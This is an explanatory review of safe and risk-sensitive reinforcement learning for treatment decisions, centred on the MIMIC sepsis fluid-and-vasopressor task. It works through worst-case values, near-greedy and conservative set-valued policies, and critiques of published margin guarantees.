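# Safe and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in healthcare: sets of acceptable treatments, treatments to avoid, and the limits of regret guarantees

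## Learning treatment rules from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making a sequence of decisions whose result shows only later. At each step, a program receives a description of the situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The action also affects the next situation. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward. Much of medicine has this form. A doctor sets a dose, watches the response and changes the dose, and may not know for weeks whether the patient will live. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a decision differs from a one-time prediction because it alters both the patient's later health and the treatments still available. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to HIV drugs, epilepsy, mechanical ventilation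 and sepsis. Besides seeking a high average result, safe and risk-sensitive versions try to limit the harm their advice can do when data are scarce or the bad outcome is death.

### The sepsis task

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. If intravenous fluid no longer maintains blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock and needs vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety. Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, gave fluid until it stopped helping, and only then started a vasopressor. Many now doubt that one pressure target suits everyone, and they still disagree about how to balance fluid and vasopressors. The right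 balance is hard to judge partly because fluid that raises blood pressure today can collect in the tissues and damage organs later.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, turned this dispute into a task that most later work has kept. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an anonymised database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each patient they used up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided the data into 4-hour steps, which made at most 18 decisions per patient. Their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), gives an average of 14.4 decisions per patient.

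At each step, the action consists of a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose. Each has five levels including none, so there are 25 actions. The original team set the dose levels at the quartiles of what clinicians had given. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, redrew the fluid levels on the advice of a critical care physician. The reward is 0 until the end, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

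| Level | Fluid per 4 hours, original | Fluid per 4 hours, redrawn | Vasopressor, original (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | up to 50 mL | under 500 mL | up to 0.08 |
| 2 | 50–180 mL | 500 mL–1 L | 0.08–0.22 |
| 3 | 180–530 mL | 1–2 L | 0.22–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 mL | over 2 L | over 0.45 |

Both versions have 25 actions, but the highest fluid level means anything above about half a litre in one and more than two litres in the other. Results from the two are therefore not directly comparable, which is easy to miss because nearly all papers describe the actions as "5 × 5 = 25".

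Choosing one of 25 actions 18 times allows roughly 10²⁵ different courses of treatment. No database could contain the outcome of each. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by breaking the course into single steps and assigning a value to each step.

### States, values and the Bellman equation

A state summarizes what the records show about a patient's condition at one decision time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the behaviour policy is the way the clinicians in the records chose. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A star marks the best achievable value.

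A hypothetical patient with two treatment decisions left illustrates these definitions. The patient arrives with low blood pressure, and at each decision the doctor gives either fluid or a vasopressor. The reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, so every value is a percentage chance of survival.

| | Fluid | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| First decision: chance that the patient is stable 4 hours later | 50% | 70% |
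| Second decision, patient stable: chance of survival | 90% | 80% |
| Second decision, patient worse: chance of survival | 40% | 60% |

The calculation runs backwards from the end. For a stable patient fluid is better, so V⋆(stable) = 90. For a patient who has got worse the vasopressor is better, so V⋆(worse) = 60. The first decision then has these values:

Q⋆(start, fluid) = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75

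Q⋆(start, vasopressor) = 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81

The best policy therefore starts with the vasopressor, switches to fluid if the patient stabilises and otherwise stays with the vasopressor, and V⋆(start) = 81. The rule behind the arithmetic is the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give in its general form:

Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′,a′) ]

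Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states that may follow. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. It is 1 in the example and was 0.99 in the original sepsis study.

A treatment's value depends on the treatments that follow it. If the policy is to give fluid both times, the first dose of fluid is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65, ten points less than when the best treatment follows it.

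Two measures of failure use these values. The suboptimality gap is the value of the best policy, or of a named comparison policy, minus the value of the policy finally learned. A program that settled on giving fluid both times would have a gap of 81 − 65 = 16 points. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. A program that gave 50 patients fluid both times before finding the best policy would have a regret of 800 points, or eight expected deaths.

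Nobody knows the percentages in the table for real patients, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated them. They grouped the patients' measurements, 48 variables per step, into 750 clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and counted how often each state followed each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action. The roughly 13,700 training patients supplied about 197,000 decisions. That is about ten per combination on average, but the decisions were spread very unevenly.

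The grouping itself also affects the advice. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the procedure four times from different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters the agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. The patients and the learning method were the same throughout, which suggests that much of the advice came from an arbitrary step in preparing the data. (100 clusters is admittedly a crude summary of sepsis, as they acknowledged.)

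### Learning by trial and learning from records

In online reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of records produced by a behaviour policy, and it collects no new data before the finished policy goes into use. Levine and colleagues also describe an intermediate setting, off-policy learning, in which the program reuses old experience but keeps adding to it.

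A program that learns from fixed patient records, unlike one that learns online, cannot correct a mistaken estimate by trying the treatment on more patients. Suppose that among 1,000 patients who got worse, two received no treatment, and both happened to live. Simple counting puts the survival rate for "no treatment" at 100%, and the maximum in the Bellman equation selects it as the best action. An online program would then try it on more patients, most of whom would die, and the estimate would fall.

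Gottesman and colleagues saw much the same thing in their 2018 study. The policies they learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ-failure scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There was almost no evidence about leaving them untreated, so no treatment could look better than aggressive treatment, which was known to have poor results.

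Hospitals have to learn rules for most high-risk treatments offline, from existing patient records, because exploring online would mean giving some patients doses that their doctors believe are wrong, for example withholding vasopressors from a patient in shock to see what happens. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) gives this as the reason most work in the field is offline. The exceptions are settings where a bad action does little harm. An app that prompts people to walk more can randomise its messages many times, which would be unethical with a dangerous drug. Randomised trials of sepsis treatment are possible, but a trial compares a few protocols and cannot test 25 doses at each of 18 decisions.

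The restriction also applies to testing. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls online evaluation impossible because researchers do not test on live patients. Its measures include how often the learned policy agrees with the clinicians. Off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how a new policy would have done, has its own problems.

### The AI Clinician and the single best dose

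The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues built in 2018, recommended only the action with the highest estimated value in each state. They tested it on a separate database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated a value of 84.5 for its policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in that database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the learned policy.

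The paper came with public code, and researchers could apply for access to the MIMIC data. By March 2019 Komorowski and colleagues counted well over a dozen preprints that used their sepsis dataset. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen sepsis studies from 2017 to 2025, eleven of which used the 4-hour step. The original team had conceded early on that four hours is quite coarse. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same patients. Policies with 1-hour or 2-hour steps did best overall, though the pattern depended on how they modelled the clinicians' behaviour.

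Researchers have kept using the task despite such objections. *medR* (2026) applies the 25 actions to 7,501 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026) also uses MIMIC-IV, with 10,826 septic shock patients, and replaces the dose levels with continuous doses. In November 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applied language models to MIMIC-III, still using the same 4-hour intervals.

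One criticism of recommending only the single best action concerns the reward. Tang and colleagues argued that when the reward counts only survival, many treatments come out nearly equal even though a doctor or patient would not regard them as equal. For example, two doses may keep the same number of people alive while the larger one causes severe side effects, or a patient may prefer the less invasive of two treatments with similar prospects. A policy that returns one action chooses between such treatments based on tiny differences in estimated value, without showing the clinician the next-best option.

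Komorowski and colleagues defended 90-day survival as the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure and urine output are quicker to measure, but the group cited trials in which pursuing such short-term targets failed to improve survival or made it worse. Gottesman and colleagues similarly warned in their 2019 guidelines that a reward for blood pressure alone could lead to harmful overdosing of vasopressors. This is a good argument against replacing survival with a short-term target, but it does not answer the complaint about near-ties. Adding the missing considerations to the reward is also difficult, because somebody must decide how many points a side effect is worth relative to a death. The choice of reward also affects the results. In *Position*, a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran 17,550 evaluations on the sepsis task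 and found that the algorithm that most often performed best changed with the reward.

The other ground is that the effects of rarely chosen actions are poorly known. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. As reassurance, they reported that clinicians had chosen the advised action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the remaining 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had chosen it 5% of the time or less. An average state has around 260 recorded decisions, so 5% is about thirteen, and a survival rate estimated from thirteen cases can easily be off by twenty percentage points. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, goes further and calls the influence of sepsis treatments on individual outcomes "largely unknowable". Komorowski and colleagues themselves described their system as nowhere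 near ready for use as a medical device.

When patient records cannot identify a single best dose, a program can still give advice that requires less evidence. A set-valued policy returns every action whose estimated value is within a chosen margin of the best, and the clinician chooses among them using information the reward omits, such as failing kidneys or the patient's wishes. A warning system only flags treatments likely to lead to death. Both methods depend on values estimated from the same uneven records, which may have poor coverage, meaning that they rarely contain the states and actions a policy would lead to. Pessimism, the practice of lowering the estimated value of actions with little evidence behind them, cannot supply the missing cases. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can guarantee, before a patient is treated, that every action in the set is nearly as good as the best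 or that a treatment without a warning is safe.

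## Policies that offer a set of near-equivalent treatments

A clinician who receives a list of acceptable treatments may choose any of them, and may choose differently four hours later. A guarantee about the list therefore has to cover every possible sequence of choices, including the worst. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) formalized this requirement in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, where they called a set-valued policy a non-deterministic policy. The article first appeared in a journal in 2011, after a shorter conference paper, *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards behind the Bellman equation.

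Their method deals with treatments that are nearly equal in value. Sets that reflect uncertainty about which treatment is best need other methods, such as those in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026).

### The worst-case value

For a set-valued policy π, let π(s) be the set of actions on offer in state s. The worst-case value is the expected total reward if the clinician always picks the action in the set with the lowest value:

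V^π(s) = min over a in π(s) of Q^π(s,a)

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ V^π(s′) ]

Together these lines are the Bellman equation with a minimum over the set in place of a maximum over all actions. A policy is ζ-optimal if

V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V⋆(s) for every state s.

The margin ζ is the largest fraction of the best achievable value that can be lost through the clinician's choices. The bound holds even for the worst choices, so it holds for all others too, without assumptions about how clinicians choose. The condition applies in every state, so the bound also holds for patients who have already deteriorated.

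Suppose the margin is 12% for the hypothetical patient with two decisions left. If the patient is stable at the second decision, the threshold is 0.88 × 90 = 79.2, so fluid (90) and the vasopressor (80) are both acceptable and the worst-case value is 80. If the patient has got worse, the threshold is 0.88 × 60 = 52.8, and only the vasopressor is acceptable, with a value of 60. At the first decision, V⋆ is 81 and the threshold is 71.3. Starting with the vasopressor is acceptable because its worst-case value is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. Starting with fluid is not acceptable because its worst-case value, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, is below the threshold.

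Adding an action to a set can lower the worst-case value but never raise it, because the old worst choice is still available. Milani Fard and Pineau also showed that the worst-case value is easy to compute for any given sets. One can reverse the sign of every reward, allow only the actions in the sets, and solve for the best policy with standard methods. That policy makes the worst possible choices under the original rewards.

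### Why a margin at each decision is not enough

Keeping every action for which Q⋆(s,a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V⋆(s) can let the chance of survival fall below that threshold, because Q⋆ assumes that the best treatment follows. In the example above, Q⋆ for starting with fluid is 75, which is above the threshold of 71.3, so this rule would include fluid in the set. But the clinician may then give a stable patient the vasopressor, which is also allowed, and the chance of survival would be 70%, more than 12% below the best.

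With two decisions the damage is small. Suppose instead that a patient faces 18 decisions, the maximum in the sepsis task. At each one the doctor can give a safe treatment with no risk of death or a risky one that kills 5% of patients. Survival is worth 100. The best policy always gives the safe treatment, so V⋆ is 100 throughout. Q⋆ for the risky treatment is 95, because 95% of patients survive it and the calculation assumes safe treatment from then on. With a margin of 5%, the acceptable set includes the risky treatment at all 18 decisions, since its value is never more than 5% below the best. If the doctor picks it every time, the patient's chance of survival is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%.

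One repair is to allow a much smaller margin at each decision. Tang and colleagues proved that if every action offered is within ε of the best one at each decision, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). The sepsis task uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so the limit is 100ε. To guarantee a total loss of no more than 5 points out of 100, every action would have to be within 0.05 points of the best one, a difference far too small to estimate reliably from patient records.

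Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, found the same problem in a more realistic model of drug treatment for high blood pressure, with ten yearly decisions. They measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and limited the total loss to 0.03 QALYs, about eleven days. They tried a statistical method that keeps, for each year, the treatments not significantly worse than the best-looking one in simulation. For 203 of 244 modelled patients, some sequence of picks from the resulting lists broke the limit, even assuming the patient model was exactly right. Cutting the lists from an average of 9.7 treatments to 8.3 brought all 244 patients within the limit. Most of the listed treatments could therefore stay, but a method that considers one year at a time could not identify which ones to remove.

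One can also keep the shortcut and find a suitable width by experiment. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) built sets from the actions that an AI agent scored within some distance of its top-scoring action, and tuned that distance on the total reward that people achieved. This tuning takes into account the losses that build up over a game when the sets are too wide. In the study, 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. With the sets, they did about 30% better than without help, and more than 2% better than the AI agent playing alone. Doing the same for sepsis would mean trying different widths on patients.

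### Searching for the largest set

Many different set-valued policies can satisfy the same margin, and whether an action belongs in one set depends on what the other sets contain. In the 18-decision example, a policy could offer the doctor the risky option at only the fifth decision or only the eighteenth, and either policy keeps the chance of survival at 95% or better. The two policies cannot be merged, because a doctor who used the option both times would lower the chance of survival to 0.95² = 90.25%.

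Milani Fard and Pineau therefore looked for the policy with the most actions in total, and gave two methods for finding it. The first is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. The second is a search that adds one pair at a time and abandons a branch once the worst-case value drops below the threshold, because adding more pairs cannot raise it. In the worst case, the running time of both methods grows exponentially with the number of pairs. The search was practical for a few hundred pairs, but the sepsis task has 18,750.

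They suspected that no fast exact method exists but could not prove it. Song and Marrero have now proved that the problem is NP-hard when some actions count for more than others, even if the model is fully known. (NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case.) They leave open whether the problem is also NP-hard when all actions count equally.

Milani Fard and Pineau used data from a randomized trial in which more than 4,000 depressed patients went through up to four steps of treatment. They described each patient by treatment step and by one of four bands on a depression score. With 19 treatments, they needed only 304 pairs of patient state and treatment. The reward was 1 for remission. At the second step, a margin of 0 gave one treatment per band. A margin of 1% added one option for the most severely depressed patients, who could then have cognitive therapy either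 alone or with the antidepressant citalopram. At 2%, each band had two to four options, and computing time had risen from 1.4 seconds to about two minutes. Milani Fard and Pineau suggested printing the results for several margins side by side, so that a doctor could use a column with fewer options when inclined to trust the system and one with more options otherwise.

Set-valued policies were tested in a web game because testing them on physicians was too costly. Players had ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages as possible containing a target word. Some players saw hints, which were highlighted words taken from a set-valued policy with a 10% margin. For three of the four target words with enough data, the hints raised the score significantly; for "marriage", it rose from 1.94 pages to 2.63. Players with hints also beat the computer playing alone. For the fourth word, where the computer's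 model was poor, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No group saw hints from only the single best action, so the experiment does not show whether a set helps more than one recommendation.

### The conservative and near-greedy rules

Tang and colleagues gave up on finding the largest policy and looked for a rule that decides about each action directly. They compared two.

The conservative rule goes back to Milani Fard and Pineau. It takes for granted that the clinician's later picks will use up the whole margin, so that the next state is worth only (1 − ζ) · V⋆(s′). An action enters the set if it is still good enough on that assumption:

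r(s,a) + γ · (1 − ζ) · E[ V⋆(s′) ] ≥ (1 − ζ) · V⋆(s)

This is safe and simple, because it needs only V⋆ and no knowledge of the other sets. It is also very strict. Rearranging the inequality gives

V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a) ≤ ζ/(1 − ζ) · r(s,a).

The immediate reward has to make up for any amount by which the action falls short of the best one. In the sepsis task, the reward is 0 until the patient's stay ends, so before then the right-hand side is 0 and only the best action, or one exactly tied with it, can enter the set, however wide the margin.

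The near-greedy rule uses the worst-case value of the sets themselves:

π(s) = { a : Q^π(s,a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V⋆(s) }

The policy π stands on both sides, since Q^π depends on the sets at later decisions. When there is a last decision, one can settle that one first and work backwards. For the 18-decision patient and a margin of 5%, the threshold is 95 throughout:

| Decision | Worst-case value, safe | Worst-case value, risky | Set | Worst-case value of the state |
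|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | 95 | safe, risky | 95 |
| 17 | 95 | 90.25 | safe | 95 |
| 16, and each one before | 95 | 90.25 | safe | 95 |

The doctor gets a choice only at the last decision, and the chance of survival never drops below 95%. With a margin of 10%, the conservative rule gives a choice only at the last decision, but the near-greedy rule gives one at the last two, since 0.95² is still above 0.90.

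The policy offers a choice at the end only because the calculation starts there. A policy that offered the same choice at the first decision would satisfy the margin equally well. Doctors might prefer that policy because the dispute about fluid and vasopressors is sharpest in the first hours, but they cannot express this preference in the rule.

### Learning the sets from experience

Working backwards requires knowing the transition probabilities. Tang and colleagues wanted a model-free method, one that learns values directly from experience, so they modified Q-learning, the standard algorithm for estimating Q⋆. Q-learning adjusts its estimate slightly after each observed step.

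1. Take as input a step size α, the margin ζ, and V⋆ for every state, none of it negative. An ordinary run of Q-learning supplies V⋆.
2. Set Q(s,a) to 0 for every state and action.
3. Begin an episode in its first state s.
4. Choose an action a, usually the best-looking one and sometimes a random one. Take it, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
5. Form a provisional set for s′, containing every action a′ with Q(s′,a′) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V⋆(s′).
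6. If the set contains anything, move Q(s,a) by a fraction α towards r + γ · min Q(s′,a′), with the minimum over the set.
7. If the set is empty, move Q(s,a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) instead, with the maximum over all actions.
8. Continue from s′ until the episode ends, then begin another. After the last episode, apply the test in step 5 to every state and return the resulting sets.

Step 6 is the only real change from Q-learning, which always uses the maximum. Step 7 is needed at the start, when all estimates are 0 and no action passes a positive threshold. The ordinary update lets the estimates rise until one does. With patient records, the program reads the next entry in a past patient's chart in step 4 instead of taking an action.

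### When states recur

Tang and colleagues proved that if no state can recur and no reward is negative, the near-greedy rule has exactly one solution and the algorithm finds it.

The proof follows the backward calculation. If no state recurs, one can put the states in order and settle the later ones first, and nothing decided about an earlier state will change them. Suppose the sets at all later states satisfy the margin. Then for any action

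Q^π(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · (1 − ζ) · E[ V⋆(s′) ] = ζ · r(s,a) + (1 − ζ) · Q⋆(s,a).

If r(s,a) is at least 0, the right-hand side is at least (1 − ζ) · Q⋆(s,a), which equals the threshold when a is the best action. The best action therefore always qualifies, so the set is never empty, and the same argument then applies to the preceding decision.

A negative reward can leave the set empty. Suppose the best treatment gives an immediate reward of −10, for instance as a penalty for side effects, and leads to a state worth 100. Then V⋆ is 90, and with a 10% margin the threshold is 81. If the clinician's later choices can lower the next state's value to 90, the treatment is worth −10 + 90 = 80, so even the best treatment falls below the threshold and the set is empty.

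Recurring states can also make the rule impossible to satisfy, as Tang and colleagues show with two adjacent states. Moving right from the second state earns 1 and ends the episode, while moving left leads back to the first. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 20%, an action in the second state must be worth at least 0.8 to be included in its set. If the set contains only "right", stepping left once and then returning is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so "left" should be included. But the worst sequence of choices then moves back and forth forever and earns nothing, so "left" should be excluded. The medical counterpart is a decision to wait, which may be harmless once but fatal if repeated at every round.

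In experiments, the near-greedy algorithm often converged even though states recurred, provided that the margin was small and γ was not close to 1. One test used a chain of five states with two actions leading forward and two leading back. With γ = 0.9 and margins up to 10%, the algorithm found sets as large as those from the exact method of Milani Fard and Pineau. With margins of 20% or more, but below 100%, it did not converge. A wide margin admits an action that lowers the worst-case value so far that the action no longer qualifies. Once the action is removed, the value recovers and the action is admitted again. A γ near 1 has a similar effect, because the worst case then includes more of the future.

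The sepsis task uses a γ of 0.99 and has recurring states, since a patient whose measurements barely change stays in the same one of the 750 clusters. Tang and colleagues suggest adding the time or the number of visits to the state description, so that no state can occur twice. This would restore the proof, but with 18 time steps there would be 13,500 states and 337,500 combinations of state and action. The original sepsis study had roughly 197,000 training decisions, so the average combination would have less than one recorded case.

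The learning theorem also requires the algorithm to update every state-action pair infinitely often. Replaying the same charts indefinitely formally meets this condition for the pairs that occur in them, but it adds no new data, so an estimate based on five cases is still an average over only those five.

### FrozenLake

FrozenLake is a standard test problem in which a character crosses a grid of ice, and a wrong step ends in the water. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Tang and colleagues added tiny rewards, between 0.001 and 0.004 on the larger 8-by-8 map, so that equally long routes differed slightly in value. As the margin grew, the near-greedy algorithm found more of these routes, and its worst-case value stayed within the margin at the settings shown.

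The conservative rule found no near-equivalent actions, which is expected when nearly all of the reward comes at the end. Thresholding Q⋆ violated the margin for every ζ between 0 and 0.04, and its sets were only slightly larger than the near-greedy ones. On a simpler chain where no state recurs, the near-greedy sets were close to the largest possible. At a margin of 3%, they averaged 2 actions, while the largest possible sets averaged 2.25.

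Because these games have known rules, the researchers could compute the true worst case and check it, which they could not do for patients.

### What a 5% margin allows

A fraction of a value is meaningful only if the value has a natural zero, and rewards usually have none. Suppose survival is worth 200 and death 100, instead of 100 and 0. This adds 100 points to every patient's return, so with γ = 1 the best policy is unchanged. For the patient with two decisions left, however, V⋆ rises from 81 to 181, and the threshold with a 12% margin becomes 159.3. Meeting it requires a 59.3% chance of survival, down from 71.3%, so starting with fluid, which failed before, now passes easily.

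With the sepsis task's rewards of +100 and −100, a best achievable chance of survival p gives V⋆ = 200p − 100, if one ignores discounting. A 5% margin then allows the following losses:

| Best achievable survival | Survival the picks may cost, rewards 100 and 0 | V⋆ with rewards +100 and −100 | Survival the picks may cost, rewards +100 and −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 points | 90 | 2.25 points |
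| 80% | 4 points | 60 | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 3 points | 20 | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 0 | none |
| 40% | 2 points | −20 | condition impossible |

In the last row the threshold is 0.95 × −20 = −19, which even the best treatment cannot reach because its value is −20. Tang and colleagues knew that their definition requires V⋆ to be at least 0, and for states where it is negative they used the ordinary update with the maximum (step 7). The method is therefore plain Q-learning for the sickest patients in the unit, those with less than roughly even odds of survival, and it provides no guarantee about a set of treatments for them. Rewards of 100 and 0 would have kept V⋆ from going negative, and with γ so close to 1 they would hardly have changed the best policy.

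A fraction may not be the right measure of acceptable loss. Tang and colleagues chose it over a fixed number of points because a loss that is tolerable for a healthy patient could be devastating for a sick one, who has less to lose. This reasoning holds for the chance of survival, but it is less convincing for the risk of death, because a fraction allows the largest loss where deaths are rare and avoidable. With rewards of 100 for survival and 0 for death, a patient with a 95% chance of survival may lose 5% of that chance, or 4.75 points, which raises the risk of death from 5% to 9.75%. Few doctors would call two treatments near-equivalent if one killed almost twice as many patients.

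Song and Marrero returned to a fixed limit on how far the worst-case value may fall below V⋆, such as 0.03 QALYs. Adding a constant to the reward raises both values equally, so it doesn't affect whether a plan meets the limit, and the limit also works when values are negative. Their method works even when states recur. It starts from a single policy that meets the limit, adds one treatment at a time, and recomputes the whole worst case after each addition, so it never needs a solution to the near-greedy equation. In their blood-pressure model, about 32.0 million American adults had more than one admissible treatment. For 93.6% of them, the method found a plan that offered a choice, even after allowing for uncertain forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol. According to the central forecast, the worst choices within these plans lost 0.0067 QALYs on average, or about two and a half days.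 Doctors can also judge a limit in days of healthy life more easily than a limit of 5% of a value that runs from −100 to 100.

### The sepsis study

Tang and colleagues applied the near-greedy algorithm to 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 2,883 died in hospital. They kept the 750 states and, in each state, allowed only actions that clinicians had taken at least five times. They estimated V⋆ and then ran the algorithm for a million episodes, each using a random patient from the training set.

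They reported that the estimates levelled off. This is weaker evidence of a solution than it seems, because they also shrank the step size exponentially during training, which eventually stops the estimates from moving whether or not they have reached a solution. The convergence theorem excludes such schedules by requiring the step sizes to sum to infinity.

With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. The critical care physician on the team thought the sets mostly looked sensible. The alternatives tended to be similar volumes of fluid when the best action was fluid alone, and similar doses of the vasopressor when it was a little fluid with a vasopressor.

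Healthier states had larger sets. The team suggested that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, which may well be right. But the margin would produce the same pattern by itself. With rewards of +100 and −100, the margin for a patient with a 95% chance of survival is more than four times as large as for one with a 60% chance, so the sets would shrink with severity even if treatments differed equally at every level of illness. Repeating the analysis with a fixed margin would help separate the two explanations.

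Oddly, when the best action was a high dose of both fluid and vasopressor, the sets often also included giving neither. The team suggested that some patients are so ill that doing everything and doing nothing lead to much the same outcome. If so, the family's wishes should count for a lot. But the result could also come from the shortage of untreated cases among the sickest patients, which had misled the policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned. Five such cases were enough to keep no treatment in the set, and some of those patients may have been less ill than their measurements suggested. Either way, a set-valued policy presents the two options as interchangeable, and the margin doesn't show the clinician how few cases support one of them.

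Finally, the team used the held-out records to estimate how patients would have done under the learned policies. For the set-valued policy, they spread 99% of the probability over the actions in each set and 1% over the others. They used two estimators, doubly robust and weighted doubly robust, which combine a model of the values with a correction from the observed outcomes.

| | Best single action | Set-valued policy, ζ = 0.05 | Loss |
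|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 91.6 | 84.3 | 8.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 92.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% |

The paper's text describes a loss of approximately 5–8% as a close match to the 5% margin. From the table, the loss is 2.7% by one estimator, well inside the margin, and 8.0% by the other, well outside it. The margin is also supposed to bound the loss from the worst picks, but these figures are for a mixture of picks from each set, which should lose less. If the 8.0% is right, the sets do not meet their guarantee, though it is doubtful how far either estimator can be trusted on records like these.

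Even the percentage loss depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Converted to survival rates, again ignoring discounting, the doubly robust estimates are 95.8% for the best single action and 92.2% for the set-valued policy. The relative loss is now 3.8%, which is within the margin, although the estimated risk of death nearly doubles, from 4.2% to 7.9%.

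## Sets that express uncertainty or competing goals

The sets in the sepsis study depend on estimated values, and an estimate from five patients can fall within 5% of the best one by luck. Tang and colleagues designed their margin for treatments whose true values are nearly equal. A system might also offer a clinician several treatments because the data are too limited to show which is best, or because the treatments serve different goals, such as keeping the patient alive and avoiding dialysis.

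The three reasons can lead to three different sets. Suppose that a hospital has records of about 6,500 similar patients on each of two treatments:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated survival | 80% | 77% |
| 95% confidence interval for survival | 79–81% | 76–78% |
| Estimated chance of avoiding dialysis | 80% | 90% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A margin of 5% keeps both treatments, because both meet the 76% threshold. A rule that drops a treatment only when the data show it to be worse keeps A alone, because B's interval lies entirely below A's. A rule for competing goals might keep B alone. If doctors consider differences under 5 points too small to matter, B's 3-point loss in survival doesn't count, but its 10-point gain on dialysis does.

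With only 260 patients per treatment, the intervals would widen to about 75–85% and 72–82%, and the rule based on uncertainty would keep both treatments. The other two sets would stay the same. An average state in the sepsis task has about 260 recorded decisions across all 25 treatments, so uncertainty would often be the main reason a set there offers more than one treatment. A doctor who receives a list of treatments needs to know which rule produced it.

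### Keeping every treatment that might be best

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* presents two ways to build sets that reflect uncertainty about a single treatment decision. One of them, the greatest lower bound method, requires a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome among patients with the same recorded characteristics x. It finds the treatment with the highest lower limit ℓ and keeps every treatment whose upper limit u reaches at least that far:

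C(x) = { a : u(x,a) ≥ max over a′ of ℓ(x,a′) }

With two more treatments in the example, the highest lower limit is A's, at 75%:

| Treatment | Patients | Estimated survival | 95% confidence interval | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 80% | 75–85% | yes |
| B | 260 | 77% | 72–82% | yes |
| C | 260 | 65% | 59–71% | no |
| D | 10 | 60% | 31–83% | yes |

D looks worse than C but stays in the set, because data from only ten patients cannot rule out that it is the best of the four. This is intended. A pessimistic method would do the opposite and lower D's value for lack of evidence. Keeping D also makes the set risky to use as advice, because a doctor who sees A, B and D together may assume D is a reasonable option even though hardly anyone has tried it.

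The guarantee is that the set contains a best treatment with at least the stated probability. Only two errors can push the best treatment out: A's lower limit may be above A's true value, or the best treatment's upper limit may be below its own true value. If neither happens, then

A's lower limit ≤ A's true value ≤ the best true value ≤ the best treatment's upper limit,

and the best treatment passes the test. With 95% intervals each error has a probability of 2.5%, so the set succeeds at least 95% of the time. This holds separately for each kind of patient, a property called conditional coverage. (Coverage here means how often a set contains a best treatment, and has nothing to do with how well the records cover states and actions.)

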